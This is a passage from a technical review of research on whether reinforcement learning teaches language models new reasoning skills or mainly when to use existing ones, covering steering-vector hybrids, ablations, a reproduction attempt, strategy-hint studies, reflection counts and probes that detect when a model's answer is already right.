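So each vector is the direction that best leads the base model to predict the thinking model's words across many positions, not one found by observing the base model while it checks a step or sets a subgoal. Adding such a vector could teach the base model something new. In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues answered that 15 vectors hold too little information to produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems, so the reasoning must come from the base model. That is a good argument about the vectors, but the hybrid also receives information from the thinking model, which runs throughout.

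### One generation step

The published version of the hybrid generates each token as follows:

1. Both models read the question and the text so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens.
2. If their first choices agree, the base model continues without steering.
3. If they differ, the sparse autoencoder reads the thinking model's activation and picks the highest-scoring category, for example "Performing Calculations".
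4. The small network reads the base model's activation and sets the strength.
5. The hybrid adds the category's vector at that strength to the base model's activation at one layer. The base model's later layers compute the next token from the result.

The thinking model's preferred token enters the text only if the steered base model also produces it.

Venhoff and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The answer is 17. The base model alone answered incorrectly. The hybrid, steered at about 12% of tokens, first estimated 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1. It checked these values at *x* = 0, ½ and 1 and answered 17, but did not prove that no larger value exists.

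Doubting the first estimate looks like the sort of behaviour RL is supposed to bring out, but none of the six categories used in this solution has a title that mentions checking. The most common were "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition". Either the base model produced the doubt on its own once steering had kept it working on the problem, or the category titles describe the vectors' effects poorly.

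### Recovery after RL and after distillation

Venhoff and colleagues report results as the share of the gap between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid recovers. For example, if the base model scores 40%, the thinking model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap. They tested nine pairs of models on school word problems (GSM8K), on the 500 competition problems of MATH500, and on another 1,000 problems from the MATH collection.

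Four of the thinking models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained by RL from Qwen2.5 base models. These pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average. DeepSeek-AI distilled four others from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues report about 11% recovery for distilled models, but this average appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both imitation training and RL. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, which would put QwQ-32B at about 20%.

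The researchers conclude from this contrast that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation changes the mechanisms. The table gives the percentage of tokens steered and the category that accounted for the most steering on MATH500.

| Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems | Most-used category on MATH500 (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
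| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | Algebraic Manipulation Steps (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 8.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | Substitution and Computation (19%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Stepwise Analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 | Performing Calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 15.8 | 12.0 | 12.1 | Metacognitive Self-Prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | 13.4 | Restating the Question (23%) |
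| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 15.0 | 12.9 | 13.5 | Problem Restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 23.3 | 23.4 | 23.7 | Evaluating Expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | 28.6 | 22.7 | 22.0 | Arithmetic Computation Steps (27%) |

For the RL pairs, the hybrid mostly steers towards calculating, planning and laying out steps, and hardly ever towards the "wait" behaviour that drew attention to DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, "Answer Declarations" accounts for 28% of the steering on MATH500, so part of what it learned may have been to state an answer and finish.

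The table also suggests that the low recovery for distilled models may not come from changed mechanisms. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the autoencoder labelled 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 as "Problem Restatement" and 17% as "Metacognitive Markers". A hybrid that uses the same vector at most steered positions can't show much about when to use different skills, whatever distillation did to the model.

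### What changed after the first version

The October 2025 version had a simpler message. It claimed that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering 12% of tokens, and it offered the same explanation for RL and distillation. Its results on MATH500, in percent, were:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
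| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

The 91% came from QwQ-32B, the pair that recovers only about 20% on average in the published version. Across GSM8K and MATH500, the four distilled pairs averaged about 43% in the October version, compared with about 8.5% in the published one. The October version also described QwQ-32B as trained by RL. An earlier abstract for ICML still counted five RL-trained models, but the final abstract lists four, with QwQ-32B as mixed. If QwQ-32B still counted as RL-trained, the RL average would be about 65%, so the contrast with distillation doesn't depend on how QwQ-32B is classified.

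The revision changed several parts of the method at once, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. The October hybrid added a *bias vector* trained to capture the overall style of the thinking model's answers. It also tried several strengths at each steered token and kept the result to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability, so the thinking model helped select the words. Finally, it prompted the base model to reason step by step. The published version gives the base model only the question in a plain question-and-answer format, so that any reasoning has to come from the steering.

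Venhoff and colleagues ran three ablations (tests that remove or scramble one component) on the October hybrid, using QwQ-32B and MATH500:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 |
| Bias vector, with the category chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Bias vector, with random directions in place of the trained vectors | 77.2 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |

They took the drop from 84.4% to 77.8% as a sign that timing is crucial. But the bias vector alone supplied 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain without any timing. Choosing the right category at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, about a third of the hybrid's gain. That figure is uncertain, because the same base model scored 59.4% and 63.4% on the same problems in two rows of the October results.

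The October result has one independent check, *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When’* (Nasvytis, December 2025). Nasvytis kept the original study's categories, retrained the steering vectors for the smallest distilled pair, and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in percent under the original scoring program and under his more lenient version.

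| | Original study | Nasvytis, original scoring | Nasvytis, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 66.4 | 78.4 |
| Hybrid | 80.8 | 51.8 | 59.4 |
| Thinking model | 80.8 | 63.4 | 70.2 |

Nasvytis concluded that he had not matched the reported numbers. His hybrid scored 14.6 or 19 points below the base model, depending on the scoring. One likely reason is the way he judged answers. The original code normally uses a language model for this, but he could not afford that, so he extracted the final number with a program. When he read ten of the hybrid's answers, he found that the program had marked some correct ones wrong because of their formatting. He also considered differences in hardware and undetected bugs as possible causes.

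The reproduction provides little evidence for or against the main claim, because the original study found no benefit for this pair either. In that study, the thinking model scored below its base model, so there was no gap to recover. (The researchers list the recovery as 0%, but their formula gives 100%, since the hybrid lost as many points as the thinking model.) Nasvytis's results show that steering can make a model considerably worse and that the scoring method can shift accuracy by 7 to 12 points.

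### What else the thinking model may pass on

The published hybrid no longer uses the thinking model to choose among candidate tokens, but it still consults that model at every position. A disagreement between the two models can mean that the base model should start a different kind of step or that it is about to make a mistake.

In the previous section's token-removal game, the base model was about to write that a player removes 2 tokens, and the RL model preferred the correct 4. In a hybrid, this disagreement would trigger steering. The RL model's choice is usually the base model's second choice, so a rough push away from the first may be enough to produce it. The hybrid would then have corrected an error of execution, but any gain in its score would count as better timing. Noticing such errors is arguably a skill itself, and here the thinking model supplies it.

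The small number of vectors doesn't limit this channel much. If the hybrid steers 12% of a 500-token answer and has 15 categories, the thinking model picks a category 60 times. Those picks could carry more than 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only ten. The hybrid is unlikely to pass answers along this way, since nobody trained it to. But the base model receives information from every disagreement and category choice, as well as from the vectors.

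Timing also may not explain the whole gap in the larger models. On the two MATH sets, the RL pairs with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters recovered 83 to 107% of the gap, whereas the 7- and 32-billion pairs recovered only about 50 to 60%. RL may have improved execution more in the larger models, or a single vector at one layer may be too crude to bring out everything the larger base models can do. One hybrid outscored its thinking model, with 107% recovery, so recovery does not simply measure how much of the thinking model's policy the hybrid has copied.

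Differences in prompting further complicate the measure. The thinking models were prompted to reason step by step, but the base models and hybrids were not. The comparison between base model and hybrid is therefore fair, but a better prompt might have closed some of their gap to the thinking model. Every test was also in mathematics, so the results do not show whether RL works the same way in programming or in open-ended tasks.

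### Steering without a thinking model

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used no thinking model. They added one vector at each layer of a base model and trained only those vectors with RL. The vectors are the same at every token, so nothing outside the base model determines when a behaviour should start. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems after RL on other MATH problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

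| Model | Before RL | RL on vectors only | RL on all weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92 |

Sinii and colleagues take this as support for the view that RL amplifies skills the model already had. They assume that a constant vector can strengthen existing features but not create new ones. If they are right, the vectors make certain behaviours more likely everywhere, and the base model's own computation determines where they appear, without guidance from a thinking model. In this report's terms, the vectors raise readiness, and the base model already had much of the discrimination.

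But much of the gap that the vectors closed probably came from the base model's failure to answer in the expected format. The reward required the model to write its answer inside a box, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 1.5% before training, whereas Akgül and colleagues measured 29.8% for the same model on their 500-problem MATH test.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), the same team trained a vector at only one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full RL training. It acted mainly on the first token of the answer, making the word "To" more likely. Placing "To" at the start of the base model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. By that estimate, the opening word alone accounts for more than a third of the gap. The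 effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the vector made "Step" the more likely opening.

Vectors at earlier layers affected more than how the answer began. One at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which the researchers think may discourage the model from ending its answer too soon. Vectors trained on one model often worked in related models. Those trained on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors. Transfer in the opposite direction gave only 38%, and one other pairing made the receiving model worse. The successful transfers suggest that related models already shared some of these directions before RL.

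### A signal the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and the model that DeepSeek-AI distilled from it. They had the distilled model write 300 reasoning traces and used another language model to find the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the base model over the same text and averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of those sentences. Subtracting its average activation over all the reasoning gave them a steering vector derived entirely from the base model.

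Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made that model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model's activations produced no backtracking at any strength tested. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74) and had the same pattern of effects. The first vector did not work by directly promoting the word "wait". Random noise also produced some extra backtracking, but much less than the vector did.

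The base model's activations already contain a direction that tends to be active before backtracking, and the thinking model learned in training to backtrack in response to it. Ward and colleagues tested whether this direction represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive, and they say they are still unsure what it represents. It is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, so it is probably only one of several signals involved.

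Whether the base model "knows how" to backtrack depends on which part of the skill we mean. Backtracking requires a sign that something may be wrong, a tendency to stop in response, and the ability to then find a better route. Ward and colleagues found evidence of the sign in the base model. Training apparently connected it to stopping, which supports the view that thinking models learn when to use their skills. But the base model never began to backtrack in their experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence that it could find a better route.

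In Flavell's terms, the researchers tried to induce the strategy and failed. A child who still doesn't rehearse when an adult prompts them may lack the skill, or the adult may have chosen the wrong prompt. Here the prompt may well have been wrong, because a vector that strengthens a sign of trouble doesn't help a model that has never learned to respond to that sign. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to produce the thinking model's words, a more direct test. But for this same Llama pair, their October hybrid recovered 56% of the gap on school problems and only 3.5% on competition problems, and the published one recovers nothing. Neither method has shown that Llama-3.1-8B can backtrack usefully.

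Other base models may differ. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is far larger, sometimes reconsiders its answers without any steering. In the previous section's problem about pairs of whole numbers, a Qwen base model wrote most of a valid check after the RL model had supplied "Wait". Llama-3.2-3B showed little backtracking until Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples. The title of Venhoff and colleagues' paper may therefore hold for only some base models. Ward and colleagues examined only one pair, a base model and a distilled thinking model, and they measured backtracking mostly by counting certain words.

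### Steering vectors that carry their own timing

Ward later worked with two other researchers on a method that puts the push and its timing into one small addition to the model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained *rank-1 adapters* on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, with every original weight fixed. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices that multiply an input *x* to give an output. A rank-1 adapter adds

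(*a* · *x*) *b*

to that output, where *a* and *b* are trained lists of numbers. The list *b* works like a steering vector, and *a* · *x*, a single number, sets how strongly it applies at each token. The researchers attached one adapter to each of 448 matrices throughout the model. Together, the adapters contain less than 0.03% as many numbers as the model itself. The table compares accuracy in percent with that of a model in which the same training changed every weight.

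| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

Ward, Riechers and Shai take this as evidence that minimal changes can bring out most of the new reasoning performance. Because each adapter yields one number per token, they could see when it was active. One was consistently active on the word "Wait", and another on single-letter variables and exponents. However, only 22% of the adapters had one clear meaning, and using their directions as ordinary steering vectors gave inconclusive results. The directions had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times their normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack.

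A small adapter does not prove that the model already had the skills. For a model of this size, 0.03% of the parameters is still nearly 10 million numbers, which could hold some new procedures. The starting model was also strong, so there was little left to gain on MATH500, and the AIME gap is 11 of 30 problems. The adapter was trained to imitate another model's solutions, not with RL.

That last point complicates Venhoff and colleagues' contrast between RL and distillation. Their hybrids recovered about 8.5% of the gap for models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, while these adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from imitating the same model. The adapters act at every layer and every token and were trained directly on the solutions, whereas the hybrid adds one of a few vectors at a single layer, and only where the two models disagree. The starting models also differ. The hybrid's low recovery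 may therefore mean that distillation taught those models new skills, or only that the hybrid's vectors are too limited to reproduce what distillation did.

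## Studies of written reasoning: skills left unused and skills made more reliable

Some researchers study the text that models write, rather than acting on a model's internal activity as steering experiments do. They collect many *reasoning traces* (the working a model writes before its answer), label the steps, and record which skills appear, how often and in what order. Some then add a hint to the prompt that names a skill or an order of steps, and check whether accuracy rises. A rise suggests that the model could already use the skill but wasn't using it unprompted, which Flavell would call a production deficiency.

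In the accuracy formula, a hint to use strategy *k* pushes *s*ₖ towards 1, so accuracy moves from its usual level, *A*, towards *a*ₖ. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems unaided. If a hint to work backwards raises that to 60%, working backwards was a better option than the model's usual mix of methods, and if the hint lowers it to 40%, working backwards was a worse one. But a hint can also supply information the model lacked.

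The labels are another weak point, because a study counts only the behaviours on its list. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues had tracked, but replaced backward chaining, which was not relevant to its task, with enumeration. The labeller is also usually another language model, which can make mistakes. Kou and colleagues compared a language model's labels of when a model revises its work with human labels, and found that the two could show opposite trends.

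### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

In a study first released in November 2025 and since revised, Li and colleagues applied the method to 192,212 traces from what they count as 18 models. Sixteen are text models, each of which answered 10,597 questions, and one is an audio model. The eighteenth is a curated set of 18,000 solutions to image problems, some of which other models had polished, so it doesn't show how any one model reasons unprompted.

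The researchers listed 28 elements from cognitive science. These include properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence, and ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect. They also include operations, such as verification and backward chaining, and controls, such as choosing a strategy or judging the limits of one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

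For comparison, Li and colleagues recorded 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and collected answers to the same problems from 15 of the text models. Ten of the problems were story problems with a definite answer. Ten asked for a diagnosis, such as why a friend who is warm in person takes a day or two to answer texts. Ten were open-ended case analyses.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces than in the human ones. This may be partly because people thinking aloud skip steps they find routine. People showed awareness of their own limits and circumstances more often than the models did.

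People and models differ most clearly in when they use the elements. From the story problems to the case analyses, people's average scores rose by 0.09 for managing goals and 0.11 for self-awareness, while the models' scores fell by 0.39 and 0.16. The models also checked their steps and their overall progress much less on the open-ended problems, while people did so about equally on both kinds. Li and colleagues point out that this fits training on problems with checkable answers, which rewards models for catching their mistakes. But open-ended problems also offer less to recompute, so some of the drop may be reasonable.

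The models also often worked in a poor order. On the larger set of diagnosis problems, 45% of traces started by drawing inferences. The traces most closely associated with success started by picking out the relevant facts. This is a correlation, so it can't show that a model would do better if it started differently.

### Hints help the stronger models

Li and colleagues tested this by writing hints. For each type of problem, they identified the sequence of elements associated with success, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the sequence into plain instructions. The instructions for a dilemma would be to set out the competing positions, think of possible resolutions, and then trace where each one leads. The hints contained nothing specific to the particular question.

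They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type. Half were problems the model had previously answered correctly and half were ones it had got wrong, so every model had room to improve and to get worse. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five weakest, five middle and five strongest models. The column for intermediate problems is calculated from the results for decision-making, troubleshooting and diagnosis.

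| Models | All types | Well-structured | Intermediate | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | −6.8 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | −3.2 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +2.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The split between strong and weak models suggests that the hints worked by supplying a choice of steps, which helps only a model that can carry the steps out. If the hints had given away part of the answer, weak models should have gained as well. In the formula's terms, *a*ₖ was above *A* for the strong models and below it for many of the weak ones. Two of the weakest models, which showed only 15 and 16 of the 28 elements with any regularity, lost 13.1 and 9.5 points.

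But not every model fits this pattern. One 8-billion-parameter model in the weak group regularly showed only 8 elements, yet it gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems while losing 22.7 on well-structured ones. Li and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the losses, that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. If so, a weak model may have the skill the hint calls for but fail because it cannot attend to the instructions and the problem together.

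The gains on open-ended problems may be overstated. When a question had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 graded each response against a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also worded the hints. Hinted responses may therefore have resembled the reference more closely without being better reasoned. This concern is greatest for dilemmas, where the gain was largest. The strong models also gained 7.2 points on story problems and 9.2 on problems about applying rules, and these gains are harder to explain this way.

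On algorithmic problems, the type closest to the mathematics used in most RL, the strong models gained only 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.6. One would expect this if training had already taught them a good selection policy for those problems and a poorer one for other types. Li and colleagues tested only models that had already had reasoning training and did not compare them with their base models, so the study cannot confirm this explanation.

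### Strategies that appear and strategies that work

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that recommending strategies because they appear in successful solutions often fails. They distinguish strategy *usage*, how often a strategy appears in successful solutions, from strategy *executability*, whether it helps a particular model when someone suggests it.

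By the accuracy formula, strategy *k*'s share of a model's correct solutions is *s*ₖ*a*ₖ / *A*, so a common strategy can account for most of them without being the best one. Suppose a model uses coordinates in 90% of its attempts at geometry problems and succeeds half the time, and uses similar triangles in the other 10% and succeeds nine times in ten. Coordinates then account for 83% of its correct solutions, even though similar triangles have a much higher success rate.

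Liang and colleagues gathered 4,895 competition problems, each with one human solution and one model solution. They broke each solution into three to five strategies and matched these to a library of 30 drawn from competition guidebooks. People relied more on added constructions, symmetry and quantities that stay constant, while models relied more on algebra and coordinates. The difference was largest in geometry and small in algebra and number theory.

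They then gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one strategy at a time and scored the answers. The strategies that appeared most often were not reliably the ones that helped most. It also mattered whether a strategy came from a human's solution or a model's. Splitting a problem into cases and setting up coordinates often helped more when taken from a model's solution. Similar triangles and prime factorisation transferred better from human solutions, although models used them less often.

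So these two models used some strategies less often than the strategies' success rates would justify. The test is more generous than Li's, though, because the suggestion came from a solution to a competition problem, where finding the right idea can be most of the difficulty. A model that succeeds after being told to factorise can execute the strategy, but it might not have recognised the need for it on its own.

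Liang and colleagues then built a system that chooses strategies for a model. On a set of training problems, it records how often each strategy leads that model to a correct answer. With *n* successes in *T* attempts, it estimates the success rate as (1 + *n*) / (2 + *T*). Three successes in four attempts give an estimate of 0.67 rather than 0.75, which reduces the influence of a short lucky run. For a new problem, the system predicts which strategies will work and suggests up to five.

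These suggestions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini by about 4 to 13 points on the 2025 AIME, where 13 points is about four of the 30 problems. On Apex, another mathematics benchmark, the gains were 2 to 5 points. Here the hints come from similar problems rather than from a solution to the same one, so the gains are better evidence of an unused skill. The system in effect replaces the model's own policy for choosing strategies with one built by trying the strategies out on that model.

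### Steps carried out more reliably

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, reached a different conclusion about what RL changes. They used GRPO to train three small instruction-following models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They then sampled 64 answers to each of 500 test problems at several *temperatures*, which control how random the sampling is.

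Before RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved easy problems much less reliably at high temperature. After RL, its success rate hardly depended on temperature. Qin and colleagues call this "temperature distillation", since the model now behaves at any temperature much as it used to at a low one. Test problems that the model had solved about 60% of the time before RL improved the most, by up to about 35 percentage points. After RL, the model still solved none of the test problems that it had previously failed on every attempt, and it solved only two such problems in the sample of training problems.

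To find out why, the researchers graded planning and execution separately. GPT-4.1-mini summarised the essential steps of the reference solution without working them out, and counted a model's plan as valid if its answer included all of them. It then checked the answers with valid plans for mathematical or logical errors. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, but larger models carried out their plans far more reliably. RL improved execution at all three sizes and had a smaller effect on planning. It reduced slips in elementary mathematics and basic logic but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about high-school mathematics.

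Qin and colleagues' summary is hard to reconcile with these grades. They blame "insufficient planning skills" for the problems that the model still could not solve after RL, but their analysis identifies execution as the main bottleneck on this test. Both could be true if the few problems that the model never solved need a plan it cannot find, because those few would have little effect on an average over 500 problems. The grades described here do not show whether this is the case.

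The study also leaves little room for the model to get better at choosing a strategy. Qin and colleagues note that high-school problems of this type mostly have a single approach, with three or four steps. Where there is only one strategy, *s* is already 1 and any gain must come from *a*. In the clock experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model two methods and a reason to choose between them. If a model in Qin and colleagues' study makes a slip, notices it and corrects it, the answer would probably count as good execution, though RL might have changed the model's decision to check. Qin and colleagues treat verification as a third skill and set it aside because small models show little of it.

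One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate choice from execution. On one problem, whether the model got the answer right depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", though the two words meant the same thing there. If RL made the word that more often led to the right answer more likely, that would count as better execution, and the token comparisons showed that RL often makes changes of this size.

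Studies of larger reasoning models have reached the opposite conclusion. Hu and colleagues survey work that represents reasoning traces as trees that branch wherever a model tries another approach. The reasoning models explored and checked more than base models, and their advantage came mainly from trying more varied approaches rather than from making fewer errors per step. The conclusions may differ because the models differed in size and training. Qin and colleagues' models seldom backtracked, so RL had little exploration to build on.

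The limit that Qin and colleagues found also depends on the task and the amount of RL data. In an artificial navigation task, a small model had to infer a sequence of moves from a coded question while ignoring a misleading clue. At first, RL only slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve. The range widened substantially when the researchers removed the misleading clue, reduced the number of possible moves or supplied four times as much RL data. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger models with more extensive training.

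### Reflection that does not help

Both sides of this dispute must explain why models often use a skill without benefiting from it. Reflection is the best-studied case. Kou and colleagues measured how often models write "wait" and how many of 500 competition problems they solve.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 4.94 | 51.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B, thinking version | 4.52 | 91.0 |
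| MiMo-7B, base | 4.95 | 65.8 |
| MiMo-7B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 3.77 | 85.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, after RL | below 0.01 | 91.4 |

The OLMo and MiMo base models write the word more often than the further-trained versions in the table, but solve far fewer problems. When developers applied RL to the fine-tuned MiMo model, its rate of using the word rose to 6.65, but its score rose only from 85.6% to 87.6%. Although the word is only a rough sign of reflection, the table rules out too little reflection as the base models' main weakness.

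Liu and colleagues similarly found that reflection does not necessarily come with higher accuracy, but they found this in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had already been through RL. For its base model, they only counted reflections, cross-checking a keyword search with a language model.

Other evidence suggests that base models can reflect usefully when someone else picks the moment. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave a model its own incorrect reasoning, followed by the word "Wait,". In one example, the model then said its answer was wrong and corrected it. The study traces this ability to pretraining. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes reflects unprompted, though far less often than a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-1.5B's internal activity already differed between reflective and non-reflective passages, which resembles the signal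 that Ward, Lin and colleagues found in a Llama base model.

One word can therefore act as a hint, but only in the right place. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that forcing a Qwen base model to write "Wait" wherever the word was fairly likely lowered its accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* placed the word directly after reasoning that was known to be wrong. The model did not have to decide when to check its work, so a successful correction shows that it can repair an error but not that it would have noticed one on its own.

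### Checking an answer that is already right

Thinking models often make the reverse mistake and keep checking after they have found the right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, to look for an internal sign that the model could stop.

The researchers split each reasoning trace at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", and had another model extract the answer each part reached and judge whether it was correct. They then trained the probe to predict this judgement from the reasoning model's final-layer activation at the end of the part. They did this for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, on mathematics and logic problems. Many of the best probes were linear, meaning that they based their predictions on a weighted sum of the activation's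 entries.

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Nearly all the probes scored above 0.7 on new problems of the kind they had been trained on, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. One exception was the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were also usually well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers they rated 90% likely to be right were right.

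The signal did not carry over to every kind of problem. For the Llama model, a probe trained on school word problems scored 0.80 on competition mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. For the same model, a probe could predict partway through a passage whether the coming answer would be right, with 65% accuracy near the start and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's answers were right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The AUC of 0.84 is better evidence because it does not depend on that proportion.

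Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether the models were using this information by ending the Llama model's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold. The table shows results on 500 competition problems.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 0 |
| Stop at 90% confidence | 88.6 | 19 |
| Stop at 85% confidence | 88.2 | 24 |

About a fifth of the model's reasoning therefore brought no overall gain in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers saved a similar share of tokens but reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe, so the benefit came from stopping at the right time on each problem.

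The title of the paper goes further than its evidence. The probe learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, and the model had no such training. The probe may also detect that a problem is easy rather than that the particular answer is right. Either way, the stopping experiment shows that the activations contain enough information for a better stopping rule than the one the model follows.

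Training seems to have strengthened this signal without teaching the model to fully act on it. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had no training in long reasoning, did much worse than a probe on the distilled model. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary model writes short solutions with only one answer to judge.

Later work is mixed on what the extra checking does. According to Hu and colleagues, reflection while a model answers mostly confirms what it has already written and rarely alters the final answer, though including reflective solutions in training data makes a model's first attempts more accurate. Kou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a model's changes of direction coincided with shifts in belief that probes could detect, so some of these changes are real. A reward that depends only on the final answer does little to teach a model to tell useful checks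 from useless ones, because a check that merely confirms a right answer doesn't lower the reward.

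## Models trained to decide when to think, use a tool or stop

Since 2025, several teams have changed the reward so that a model earns more for a right answer reached without long reasoning. Their models can already answer with or without long reasoning, or learn to before RL begins, so RL should mainly change which they choose. In most of these experiments, however, the models' skills also improved, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing better.

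### The price of thinking

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*_short when it answers straight away and *p*_long when it first writes out its reasoning. The rule that such training approximates is to think only if

*p*_long − *p*_short > price of the extra tokens

The penalty for reasoning is measured in units of success, so a penalty of 0.10 means developers would give up ten percentage points of accuracy to save the extra tokens. If reasoning raises success from 95% to 97%, the gain is 0.02 and the model should answer straight away. If it raises success from 30% to 65%, the gain is 0.35 and the model should think. Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether the model should think, because reasoning that raises the chance of solving a very hard problem from 1% to 3% also gains only 0.02.

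The gain from thinking depends on what the model can already do. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thinking as a way for an agent to change its internal state so that it acts better. On this view, RL produces thinking only if the starting model already has behaviours that thinking can trigger.

### A bonus for skipping the reasoning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These models normally write long reasoning, then a marker that ends it, then a short solution. If the marker comes first, they skip the reasoning. The researchers wanted the model to skip as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original. Their method has four steps:

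1. Sample 16 answers to each of 40,000 mathematics problems from the original model, and record its success rate on each problem.
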